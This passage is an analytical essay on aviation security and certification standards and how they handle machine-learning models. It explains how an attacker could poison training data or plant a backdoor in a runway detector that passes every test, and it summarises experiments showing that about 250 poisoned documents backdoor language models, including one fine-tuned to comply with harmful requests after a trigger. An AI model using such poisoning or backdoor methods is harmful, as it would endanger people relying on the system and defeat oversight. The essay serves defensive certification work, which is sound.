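SALs and DALs look alike, and even people close to the standards mix up the levels. RTCA's *March 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Final* (2026) record a European plan to recognise ASTM's guidelines for "SAL level 1-3". The September minutes clarify that the plan concerned levels of small aeroplane, not security assurance levels.

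DALs and SALs both grade rigour according to how bad the consequences could be. A DAL applies to a function or a piece of equipment and depends on what happens if it fails, whereas a SAL applies to a security measure and depends on what an attacker could do if the measure were absent or broken.

A high DAL is not a substitute for a high SAL. The conference paper *Safety Critical Software and Security* (2018) tested how much security DO-178C provides as a by-product. It took a catalogue of 113 software security activities and worked out the fewest a developer could perform while still complying with each DAL. It found that organisations with very little security maturity could still do well against DO-178C. Their software may be secure, but its DAL gives no reason to think so.

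The harder case is a measure with a high SAL inside equipment with a low DAL. For example, a hypothetical cabin router provides passengers with wifi and receives the aircraft's position from the avionics for the moving map. If the router fails, passengers lose the internet and the map, so its DAL is low. The router also runs the firewall that keeps passengers' laptops off the avionics network. If an attack through the router could have a catastrophic effect, the firewall needs a high SAL.

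The firewall could still be vulnerable even if its engineers developed and attacked it as thoroughly as ED-203A specifies, because it shares a processor and an operating system with the software that serves web pages to passengers. That software was cheap to develop because its failure hardly matters. An attacker who finds a bug in it may be able to take control of the operating system and switch the firewall off without finding a flaw in the firewall itself.

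#### Raising the DAL

The Italian guidance deals with this by requiring that an item's DAL be no lower than its security level, although it states that the analyses behind the two scales are not directly linked. In its example, a flight control computer has DAL A and a communication computer has DAL C. The communication computer is more exposed to attack, and the security assessment raises its security level to B, so its DAL must also rise to B.

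This rule is easy to apply, and it improves the neglected software around the security measure. Better-tested software will probably have fewer bugs for an attacker to exploit. But the rule could make equipment like the cabin router much more expensive, and manufacturers may be unable to get the required evidence for commercial software. The 2018 paper also suggests that much of the extra work would go into activities that were not designed with attackers in mind.

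#### The FAA's position

The FAA told the committees in September 2025 how it would approach the same case, and its answer leaves the DAL alone. According to RTCA's minutes, the applicant should describe how the protections:

- prevent an attacker from bypassing the security control
- maintain isolation
- prevent an attack from spreading to the rest of the aircraft
- meet their intended objective in a low-DAL system

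The FAA added that the applicant might need an issue paper and that it was open to alternatives.

For the cabin router, this would mean an argument about architecture. The manufacturer might run the firewall on a separate processor so that a compromised web server cannot change the firewall's rules. It might also use hardware that only lets data flow out of the avionics, which would stop an attack from reaching them even if the firewall were compromised.

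This seems the better answer because it addresses how an attacker would get past the firewall. But it sets no threshold, so two applicants with similar routers could agree with the FAA on different amounts of isolation. RTCA set up SC-216 because of such inconsistent agreements.

#### What ER-042/RR-003 clarifies

The committees were preparing a set of frequently asked questions that could make such cases more consistent. They had decided by 2023 that a full revision of ED-203A would take a long time and that the FAQ would reach the industry sooner. By December 2025, the draft FAQ included a section on SAL and DAL based on the FAA's latest guidance.

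EUROCAE published the document in July 2026 as ER-042, which is identical to RTCA's RR-003. Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, says it clarifies the guidance in ED-203A. ER-042 answers common questions about using ED-202B and ED-203A in aircraft programmes and includes longer discussion papers on the more complex topics. His notice does not list the questions, so it is unclear from the notice whether the final text includes the section on SAL and DAL, though the committee had no recorded plan to drop it.

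Members disagreed about how much authority the document should have. In December 2025, an EASA representative reminded the committee that the document only clarified existing guidance, so it did not need to be a full standard. A Dassault representative wanted an open consultation anyway, because EASA might refer to the document. As a report, it can help applicants and authorities interpret ED-203A the same way, but it adds no requirement. Any new requirement would have to wait for the next revision of the standard, DO-356B.

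The draft also lacked guidance on commercial off-the-shelf components. The committee had removed the topic and in December had not yet formed a team to take it up. EASA called this guidance critical because applicants justify these components in very different ways. Some cite a product's service record, while others rely on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products.

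### The G-32 standards

G-32 has gone further on third-party components. Its three documents cover the whole system (JA7496), software (JA6678) and hardware (JA6801), and SAE International intends organisations to use them together.

#### JA7496, the security engineering plan

JA7496, issued on 1 June 2022, is the only one of the three that SAE International is known to have published. According to the published scope of SAE International's *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Engineering Plan (CPSSEP)* (2022), it sets out practices for managing the security of a cyber-physical system throughout its life. Engineers assess how the security requirements will affect the system, assess the risks to its functions, and address weaknesses and vulnerabilities. They also consider how people operate and command the system and how they control changes to its configuration, and they validate and verify the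 design.

G-32 pays particular attention to *weaknesses*, the underlying faults that give rise to vulnerabilities. SAE International said when it announced JA7496 that the standard would advance knowledge of how weaknesses enter a system and how attackers exploit them, and would establish common methods for identifying them. WG-72's engineers also look for weaknesses, but then judge each by the harm it could do to an aircraft in flight. G-32 also writes for banks and hospitals, so it can't build its method around a single kind of harm.

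#### JA6678 and JA6801, software and hardware assurance

Most of what is public about JA6678 comes from a position paper that SAE International sent to NIST to promote it, before the committee had voted on the text. As the paper describes it, engineers treat software inside the security perimeter, where the system they are protecting runs, differently from software outside it. They also assess compilers, other tools and developers' computers, which SAE International thinks other standards often neglect.

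Until a team has established that software from outside the project is trustworthy, every risk assessment must count it as a vulnerability if the team wants to put it inside the perimeter. If the software stays outside but exchanges data with the system, it counts as a potential attack source until then.

In the display example, G-32's rule would initially treat a commercial graphics library in the display computer as a vulnerability, even if nobody had ever found a flaw in it. It would initially treat the software on the airline's maintenance laptop as a potential attack source. ED-203A also requires engineers to look for vulnerabilities in commercial products, but a product effectively passes if they find none. G-32's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the product.

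The rule's usefulness depends on what establishes trust. The position paper mentions software's *provenance*, a record of where it came from and how its developers worked. It says developers who follow JA6678 should produce the basis for such a record, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to establish trust.

JA6678 classifies testing methods by how much the tester knows about the software and its security requirements. White-box testers have full knowledge, grey-box testers have partial knowledge, and black-box testers have none. Testers can examine the code, watch it run, or do both, and they report how far the software meets its security objectives. The organisation then decides whether the remaining risk is within its own tolerance. An aircraft manufacturer can't make that decision alone, because it has to satisfy the authority.

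SAE International has published less about JA6801. The position paper describes using hardware as a "trust anchor" for software. For example, a chip that nobody can reprogram might hold the key for checking signatures, so that altered software could not replace the key with its own.

SAE International planned to ballot both documents in December 2021 but still described them as works in progress in an August 2022 magazine article (SAE International, 2022). It is unclear whether it has issued either since. Outside aviation certification, *Clear Demand Signal Needed for CHIPS Success* (2024), a paper by the American defence-industry association NDIA, cites JA7496 in discussing assurance standards for microelectronics.

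#### Acceptance by aviation regulators

No civil aviation regulator is known to accept a G-32 document as a means of compliance. Papageorgiou lists ED-202A, ED-203A and ED-204A, with their American equivalents, as the standards recognised in EASA's AMC 20-42. In September 2025, EASA was planning to add ED-202B, ASTM's practice and a standard for electric vertical take-off aircraft.

EASA has been reviewing AIR7368, an information report on engines and propellers from another SAE committee. An information report cannot serve as a means of compliance, so SAE would first have to promote it to a recommended practice. In December 2025, EASA considered AIR7368 too immature to recognise. G-32's documents do not appear in the committees' 2025 records of what regulators were reviewing.

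G-32's public material does not mention machine learning either. It does not appear in the scope of JA7496, the announcement of that standard, or the position paper on all three documents. The full text of JA7496, which is for sale, might mention it, but G-32 did not set out to cover machine learning.

### Applying the methods to trained weights

Suppose the airliner also has a camera system that finds the runway, and its supplier delivers the trained model as a file of 20 million weights. WG-72's method works well for securing the file's delivery to the aircraft. The supplier signs the file, the onboard computer checks the signature, and engineers give the check a SAL and try to defeat it. They can also fuzz the program that reads the file, since a malformed file could crash it. They then have good evidence that the aircraft is running the model the supplier signed.

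This evidence doesn't help if somebody tampered with the model before the supplier signed it. A tampered model could work normally until a certain pattern appears beside the runway, and then place the runway 50 metres too far to the left. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a *backdoor*. It fits ED-202A's definition of a vulnerability because it is a flaw that somebody could exploit. But most of the refutation activities are meant to find faults in code, and here the code correctly performs the arithmetic its programmers intended.

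A static analyser would therefore find nothing wrong, and a list of numbers cannot break a coding standard. A fuzzer watches for crashes and hangs, but the backdoored model returns an ordinary-looking position. The fuzzer also uses new paths through the program to choose which inputs to pursue, but in a typical model almost every picture takes the same path, so one picture may be enough to run nearly every line of the code.

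Without that guidance, the fuzzer can only try inputs at random. The number of possible 100 by 100 pixel greyscale images, with 256 shades per pixel, has 24,083 digits. A week of testing at 1,000 images a second would cover only about 600 million of them. Penetration testers could try likely patterns and might find a backdoor by luck, but failing to find one this way would be weak evidence that there is none.

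Formal proof can show that the model's arithmetic never overflows, but not that the model always finds the runway, because nobody can write the complete description of a runway that such a proof would require.

G-32's rule on outside software has an advantage here because it applies even if nobody has found the flaw. If the rule extends to model weights, a model from another company would count as a vulnerability until the manufacturer had established trust in it. The attention to development tools would also cover the computers and programs used for training.

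G-32's testing categories fit machine-learning models less well. A tester who has all 20 million weights has complete access to the model, which would normally mean white-box testing, but cannot tell from reading the weights what the model will do with a new picture. In practice, the tester may learn little more than someone without the weights.

Provenance also has to cover training data. The position paper discusses code, hardware and tools, but a collection of runway photographs used for training falls outside these categories. If somebody altered the photographs before an honest supplier bought them, the supplier could train, sign and deliver a backdoored model even if its own computers were well protected.

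## What machine-learning assurance shows, and how an attacker changes it

WG-72's and G-32's methods barely reach training data, but the engineers who check a model for safety do examine it. EASA calls their work *learning assurance*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, quotes the agency's definition. Learning assurance covers planned actions to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The model must also meet its requirements, cope with inputs it has not seen before (generalisation) and keep working when inputs vary slightly (robustness).

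Learning assurance might catch a photograph that an attacker has altered, because the alteration is an error in the data. But engineers designed these checks to find accidental errors, and an attacker may try to avoid detection.

### The unpublished standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is due to become the industry standard for learning assurance, but it is still a draft. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites it as unpublished on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

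A first SAE ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from members and registered non-members until mid-September. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. According to EUROCAE, EASA has already referred to the draft in its proposed rules on AI. An applicant still can't cite the draft as a finished standard, and its supporting information and worked examples are not due until June 2027.

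In the meantime, European applicants rely on EASA's concept papers, which set out what the agency expects. The second paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA turns the papers' objectives into special conditions for individual projects. It initially accepts only models trained offline with supervised learning, and none at DAL A or B.

The FAA has instead started from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is only DAL D. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that records how this evidence could show compliance.

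### Learning assurance step by step

Aircraft engineers often draw development as a V, in which they work down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests at each level. ED-324 uses a W, which joins two Vs. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about a processor for running machine-learning models, describes the first V as covering design and validation, and the second as covering implementation and verification on the target hardware, the computer that will be installed in the aircraft.

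#### Requirements and data

The work begins with the functional hazard assessment, as for any other function. If the resulting level is above DAL C, the applicant can't use the standard. Otherwise, engineers draw a boundary around the *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them. In the runway detector, the constituent would include the program that crops and rescales each picture. EASA doesn't let an applicant lower the constituent's level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

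Next, engineers define the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the function has to work. For the runway detector, these might be daylight approaches to paved runways 30 to 60 metres wide, with visibility of at least five kilometres. They need to write these requirements independently of the pictures, so that they can check whether a picture is wrong or an important kind of picture is missing.

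The ODD determines what data to collect. A simple plan covering four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, ten kinds of runway and five distances would have 1,000 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would make 100,000. Some combinations will be rare, and if a supplier fills them with whatever pictures are available, the model may perform worst in the conditions where pilots most need it.

EASA's objectives require engineers to define what counts as good data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then check the data against that definition. For example, they might compare a runway's label with its surveyed position.

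They then divide the pictures into training, validation and test sets. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the test is too easy. Keeping all the pictures of an airport in the same set avoids this.

#### Training and verification

Before training, engineers choose the type of model, the training algorithm and the measures of performance. EASA also has them identify the training environment, which includes the computers and software libraries. If they want certification credit for this environment, they must qualify it, which means producing evidence that it works correctly.

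Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the finished model. This makes sense for accidental faults, because any that matter should show up when engineers test the model. But an attacker who tampers with the training software can design a fault that ordinary tests won't reveal.

Engineers next measure the trained model's performance on the independent test set. They must also calculate a *generalisation bound*, which is a limit on how much worse the model might do on new pictures. These bounds are hard to calculate for large models. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives.

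Robustness tests add small disturbances, such as noise or blur, to the input and check that the output stays about the same. Engineers may also produce a heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the model most. If it highlights a car park beside the runway, the model may have learned to rely on car parks.

#### Implementation on the aircraft

Engineers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer on the aircraft. They might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves 256 possible values. This changes each weight slightly, and in a model with 20 million weights the changes could add up to a noticeably different answer.

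EASA therefore requires engineers to document every such conversion and show that it hasn't made the model worse. The contents list of EASA's first concept paper has separate entries for verifying the learning process and for verifying the "inference model", the version that runs on the aircraft. The existing standards still apply to the code and hardware that run the model. If the manufacturer later changes the hardware, it must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

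Throughout the project, engineers keep records that link the raw data to the delivered model. If the detector behaves oddly, they can look up which images and settings were used to train it. They can also confirm that the weights on the aircraft came from a known training run.

### What the committee's documents cover on security

The committee's first publication, AIR6988/ER-022, examined why existing standards could not deal with machine learning. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) describes it as a gap analysis. According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), it reviews standards for developing software, hardware and systems. Neither description mentions security standards, so it is unclear whether the committee reviewed ED-202A or ED-203A.

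The main gaps concern how engineers design and check a system. Besides traceable code, SAE International and EUROCAE list two assumptions that a trained model breaks. The first is that engineers design from knowledge, expressed in requirements and models, and the second is that other people can understand and audit the design. These gaps exist whether or not anyone is attacking the model.

*Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, an Aviation Week article by Warwick, reported the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the narrower claim that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. This claim fits better with ED-324, which builds on the existing standards instead of replacing them.

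The second publication, AIR6987/ER-027, is a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques for aircraft and air traffic systems, with particular attention to supervised learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) states that the taxonomy is not meant to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations, so it contains no security requirements for applicants.

The clearest public wording on ED-324's scope is in the committee's slides of August 2025, which list "out of scope: Information security & Human factors considerations" for the first issue. The slides don't assign security to G-32 or WG-72. The committee's new security subgroup planned to consult G-32, along with EASA, the FAA, S-18 and the international standards body ISO. WG-72 also lends expertise to WG-114, but this doesn't amount to taking over the work.

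WG-114 plans a separate report on information security concerns in AI development, with the same target date as ED-324. The report will be an ER, which is only advisory, so an applicant who follows the first issue of ED-324 will have to find security requirements elsewhere.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose engineers test the runway detector on n approaches and it never fails. If its true chance of failing on any one approach is p, the chance of n clean approaches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

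(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such test campaigns would have produced a failure. Engineers can therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300,000 approaches without a failure, the bound is one failure in 100,000. A single failure in those approaches would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or one in 63,000.

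The accepted probabilities for failure conditions are per flight hour, so each hour counts as one test in the table below. The table uses the earlier hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, which together fly three million hours a year.

| Failure condition | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Clean hours needed | Time for the whole fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about five weeks |
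| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Nobody can test a new system for 1,000 years before approving it. But because engineers can't trace a model's weights to requirements, assurance depends more on testing than it does for ordinary software. In its slides, the committee calls its approach performance-based because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The DAL C limit restricts this approach to systems for which enough testing is at least conceivable.

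A test set of 300,000 pictures can contain far fewer independent tests. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 1,200 during a two-minute approach, all of the same runway in the same weather, so 300,000 pictures come from just 250 approaches. If the detector tends to fail on whole approaches, n is only 250 and the bound is 1.2%, or about one approach in 80.

The tests also have to match the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. If 1% of the 300,000 approaches are to snow-covered runways, only 3,000 tests cover snow. The bound for snow alone is one in 1,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall figure. An airline that flies mostly in northern Norway would be wrong to rely on the overall figure.

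Finally, if the detector fails on one picture in a test set and engineers retrain it until it succeeds, rerunning the set no longer gives an independent result.

### When an attacker chooses the input

A failure rate is an average. If P(x) is how often picture x occurs in normal operation, and f(x) is 1 when the model fails on that picture and 0 when it doesn't, then

failure rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. Test engineers try to draw pictures as P does, so that their result applies to normal flights. An attacker can leave the model as it is and change P.

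For example, suppose the detector misplaces the runway when a certain arrangement of pale rectangles lies to its left. Greenhouse roofs happen to produce this arrangement on one approach in a million. If engineers test the detector on 300,000 random approaches, there is a 74% chance that none of them includes the arrangement. The engineers would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below one in 100,000.

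An attacker who knows about the weakness lays out pale sheets in a field beside one runway. The frozen model makes the same mistake each time it gets the same picture. If wind or poor light spoils the arrangement half the time, the detector still fails on 50% of approaches to that runway, which is 50,000 times the bound. The engineers' calculation was correct, but only for scenery that nobody has arranged to fool the detector.

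The attacker first has to find the weakness, and a low failure rate makes that harder. But someone with a copy of the model can test it on a computer without flying. At 1,000 pictures a second, a random search would take an average of 17 minutes to find a one-in-a-million failure and about 12 days to find a one-in-a-billion failure. The attacker must also recreate the picture in front of a real aircraft, which rules out many failures the search would find.

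An attacker who has planted a backdoor already knows its trigger and doesn't need to search for one. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary pictures, even three billion clean tests won't reveal it. The committee's slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so a backdoored model that passed every test would be classed as correct and qualified.

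Altered test data can hide a problem too. If a dishonest supplier provides both the training and test images and moves all the runway labels 50 metres to the left, the model will learn the wrong position. It will still score well on the test, because its wrong answers match the wrong labels.

The slides also apply the label "random hardware" to the sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links that support the model. This label leaves out an attacker who sends false images over a data link when they would do the most harm.

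### Whether careful engineering already stops attacks

Learning assurance can stop some attacks even though nobody designed it for that purpose. In the example of the moved labels, an engineer who compared a few with surveyed runway positions would notice the error. Even if the supplier had moved only one label in ten, a check of 100 random pictures would almost certainly include at least one moved label.

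Random checks are much less effective when only a few pictures have been altered. Vassilev, in slides published by NIST, says an attacker needs to alter only about 0.001% of the data to cause failures, which would be ten pictures in a set of one million. He was discussing generative AI, so the share for a runway detector could be quite different.

If engineers checked 10,000 of the million at random, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 260,000. An automatic comparison with survey data could cover every picture and would find any label that somebody had moved, but it would miss altered pictures whose labels are still correct.

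Engineers can use records of the training process to detect weights that were replaced after training, by comparing the delivered file with the recorded one. If a supplier's photographs later turn out to be tainted, engineers can also use the records to find which models were trained on them. But the records don't reveal that the photographs are tainted, and engineers who retrained the model from the recorded data could easily end up with the same backdoor.

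Robustness tests make a model harder to fool, but testing with random noise is a weak substitute for testing against an attacker. Suppose a simple model takes a 100 by 100 picture, adds up half of its 10,000 pixel values and subtracts the other half. If noise makes each pixel one shade lighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 100. An attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can move it by 10,000. Real models are more complicated, but they can pass a noise test and still fail under attack for the same reason.

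Formal methods avoid this problem. For a given picture, engineers may be able to prove that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer, whether an attacker chooses the change or it happens by chance. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods that EASA is following as possible means of compliance. But such a proof applies only to pictures close to the ones the engineers checked, so it may not cover a painted marking beside the runway, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

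The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) concludes that current guidance gives no protection against *data poisoning*, the deliberate alteration of training data. This conclusion is fair for the standards that cover software on the aircraft, but too strong if EASA's data objectives count as guidance, because label checks and good records would expose a careless attacker.

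A manufacturer could get more protection from the same tests by photographing and labelling its own test set and keeping it from the training-data supplier. If the supplier had moved labels in bulk, the manufacturer would discover it because the model's answers would disagree with the manufacturer's measurements. The manufacturer would still miss a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in its photographs.

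## Tampering with training data and trained models

A dishonest supplier could tamper with a runway detector, but so could a labelling contractor who changes a few labels, an intruder who alters the training software, or an employee who edits the finished weights. These changes can all look like ordinary engineering mistakes, and some of the checks that catch the mistakes also catch the attacks.

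### Attacks and the accidents they resemble

An attacker can poison training data by adding, removing or retouching pictures, or by changing only their labels. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data or by editing the model's weights. Poisoning can also do harm without a backdoor. For example, if a supplier removed every picture of a wet runway, the detector would probably do badly on all wet runways, even without a trigger.

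Somebody could change a trained model's weights while the file sits on a server, and a damaged disk can change them too. A checksum stored next to the file reveals only the damage, because an attacker can replace the checksum as well. Engineers can catch both if they compute a fingerprint of the file, called a *hash*, as soon as training ends and store it where people with access to the weights can't change it.

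Attacks on training tools are harder to notice. The tools include the libraries, scripts and computers that turn pictures into weights. A compromised program could add a trigger to some pictures in memory, on their way to the model. The files on disk would stay clean, so every check of the data set would pass. The Aerospace Industries Association names both the data set and the environment in which engineers build a model as sources of safety risk. It concludes that the existing standards for airborne software and security may help secure the application on the aircraft but cannot protect the aircraft completely.

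Pretrained models add another supplier. Many developers start with a model that another company has trained on millions of general pictures and train it further on their own pictures, which saves data and computing time. They inherit any backdoor in the original model, and they often have no copy of the pictures it was trained on to check.

| Tampering | Innocent counterpart | Check that can catch both | Check that may catch only the accident |
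|---|---|---|---|
| Altered labels | Mislabelling | Comparing every label with the runway's surveyed position | Looking at a small random sample |
| Pictures added or removed | Sampling bias | Counting pictures for each combination of conditions in the ODD | Comparing overall averages, such as brightness |
| Backdoor | A chance association, such as relying on a car park | Testing on pictures that contain the trigger | Making heatmaps of ordinary pictures |
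| Altered weights | File corruption | Comparing the file with a hash kept elsewhere | Comparing it with a checksum stored beside it |
| Compromised training tools | A bug in the training software | Repeating the training on separate computers and comparing the weights | Testing the finished model on ordinary pictures |
| Tampered pretrained model | A pretrained model with gaps in its data | Repeating the supplier's training from inspected data, which is rarely possible | Measuring accuracy after further training |

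A check is more likely to catch an attack if it compares the data or the model with something the attacker could not also change. For example, a labelling contractor who moves a label can't change the airport's survey to match. Similarly, a supplier can't remove wet runways from an ODD that the manufacturer wrote beforehand.

If the ODD calls for 100 pictures of wet runways at dusk, a lazy or malicious supplier could take them all from a single approach and still pass these checks, because the count would be right. Counting separate approaches and airports would reveal the problem.

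Repeating the training to check for tampering works only if engineers have fixed the random starting weights, the order of the pictures and the order of the arithmetic. Otherwise two runs will produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. If both computers use the same compromised library, the weights will match and both copies will contain the backdoor.

Engineers can sometimes recognise an attack because the errors are too similar. Accidental labelling mistakes should place the runway too far left about as often as too far right. If 20 labels are misplaced, the odds of them all being off in the same direction by chance are about one in 500,000. A misaligned camera could also produce this pattern, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove tampering.

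### Why a backdoored model can pass its tests

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one input in a million. If engineers test the model on n random inputs, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

For a test set of 100,000 inputs, the probability that the backdoor would have no effect on the results is about 0.90. The table gives this probability for larger test sets and rarer triggers.

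| Random test inputs | Trigger in one input in a million | Trigger in one input in 10 million | Trigger never occurs by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 million | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 million | 5% | 74% | 100% |
| 10 million | less than 0.01% | 37% | 100% |

An attacker can choose a trigger that belongs in the last column, such as a sign with an unusual pattern that nobody has ever put beside a runway.

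Engineers may also fail to recognise a backdoor when the trigger does occur. If the detector normally misplaces the runway in one picture in 1,000, a test on 100,000 pictures will produce about 100 errors. One more error, caused by the backdoor, would hardly change the total. To find the backdoor, the engineers would have to study each error and notice that one had an unusual cause.

A backdoored model can even score higher on the test than a clean one. Suppose a supplier delivers 100,000 pictures, of which 250 contain the trigger and have labels that place the runway 50 metres too far left. If engineers set aside a random tenth for testing, it will include about 25 of the poisoned pictures. A backdoored model's answers on these will count as correct because they match the false labels. A clean model would place the runway correctly, and the test would count about 25 errors against it.

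### Experiments on how much poison is enough

Tests can miss a backdoor, so it matters how much of the training data an attacker must control to plant one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this for large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

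Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. For the largest model in the 2025 experiments, that share would have been about 155,000 poisoned documents, which would be hard to insert unnoticed.

#### Training from scratch

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

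The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and by the end of training it rose by more than 200.

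#### Switching from English to German

The second set of experiments used Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack succeeded after about the same number of poisoned examples each time, but it needed more when many were packed into the same training step.

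Pythia kept writing English when the researchers replaced the trigger with a similar phrase, so an engineer who guessed almost the right phrase would still have missed the backdoor.

#### Fine-tuning a finished model

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a task by training it further on example questions and the desired answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service.

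These experiments cover simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. More than 1,700 further steps of clean training gradually weakened the German backdoor, and how much depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues describe earlier results on persistence as inconclusive. A manufacturer that buys a pretrained model therefore can't count on training it further with clean pictures of its own to remove a backdoor.

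### From language models to runway detectors

The number 250 does not apply to a runway detector. A detector with 20 million weights is one-thirtieth the size of the smallest model in the study, and it learns from images. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so a small detector might need more poisoned images. But developers usually train an image model on the same images many times, which could increase the influence of each poisoned one. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

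The trigger would also be less consistent than a typed phrase, because the appearance of a sign beside a runway changes with distance and light. An attacker would probably have to include many views of the sign in the training data. The model might then react to a wider range of shapes, making ordinary scenery more likely to set off the backdoor during testing.

The training data is also harder for an attacker to reach. Language models train on web pages that almost anyone can edit, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Runway photographs come from the manufacturer's own flights or from a few suppliers, so an attacker would need a break-in or an insider. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to this case, since developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but researchers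 have studied less how feasible that is. If the manufacturer starts from a pretrained model, the model's supplier may have trained it on pictures from the web.

The finding that a large amount of clean data may do little to dilute the poison probably does carry over. This is a problem for any data-quality rule that limits errors by percentage. If a manufacturer accepts up to 0.1% wrong labels, a set of one million pictures may contain 1,000 of them. They would do little harm if they were scattered at random, but if an attacker used all 1,000 for pictures with the same trigger and the same false position, the model could well learn the backdoor.

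Poisoning is easier to find in a small data set because people can inspect a larger part of it. If 250 of 100,000 pictures are poisoned and engineers inspect 1,000 at random, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture. If the same 250 were in a set of 10 million, the chance would be 2.5%. The engineers also have to recognise the picture as suspicious, which is easier with a misplaced label than with an extra sign in the grass.

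Filtering may not catch everything either. Bouaziz and colleagues, whose work the 2025 paper discusses, taught a language model to give chosen responses to certain prompts without including those prompts in the training data, so an engineer searching the data for the trigger would not have found it. Souly and colleagues recommend more research on filtering, methods that search the trained model for backdoors, and further training on clean data.

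### Part-IS and the organisations that hold the data

The airworthiness security process concentrates on the aircraft, but the photographs and training computers are on the ground. In the European Union, Part-IS addresses security on the ground by regulating organisations. EASA's *FAQ n.139296* explains that an aircraft that meets the security requirements of CS 25.1319 is among the things an airline must protect under Part-IS, and that the airline must add organisational procedures to those that came with the aircraft's certification.

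Part-IS consists of two regulations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) has applied to aircraft designers and producers since 16 October 2025. The second, for airlines, maintenance companies and other organisations, has applied since 22 February 2026, as EASA had announced. Organisations must run an *information security management system*, a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing risks to information that could affect aviation safety.

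#### How it would apply to a runway detector

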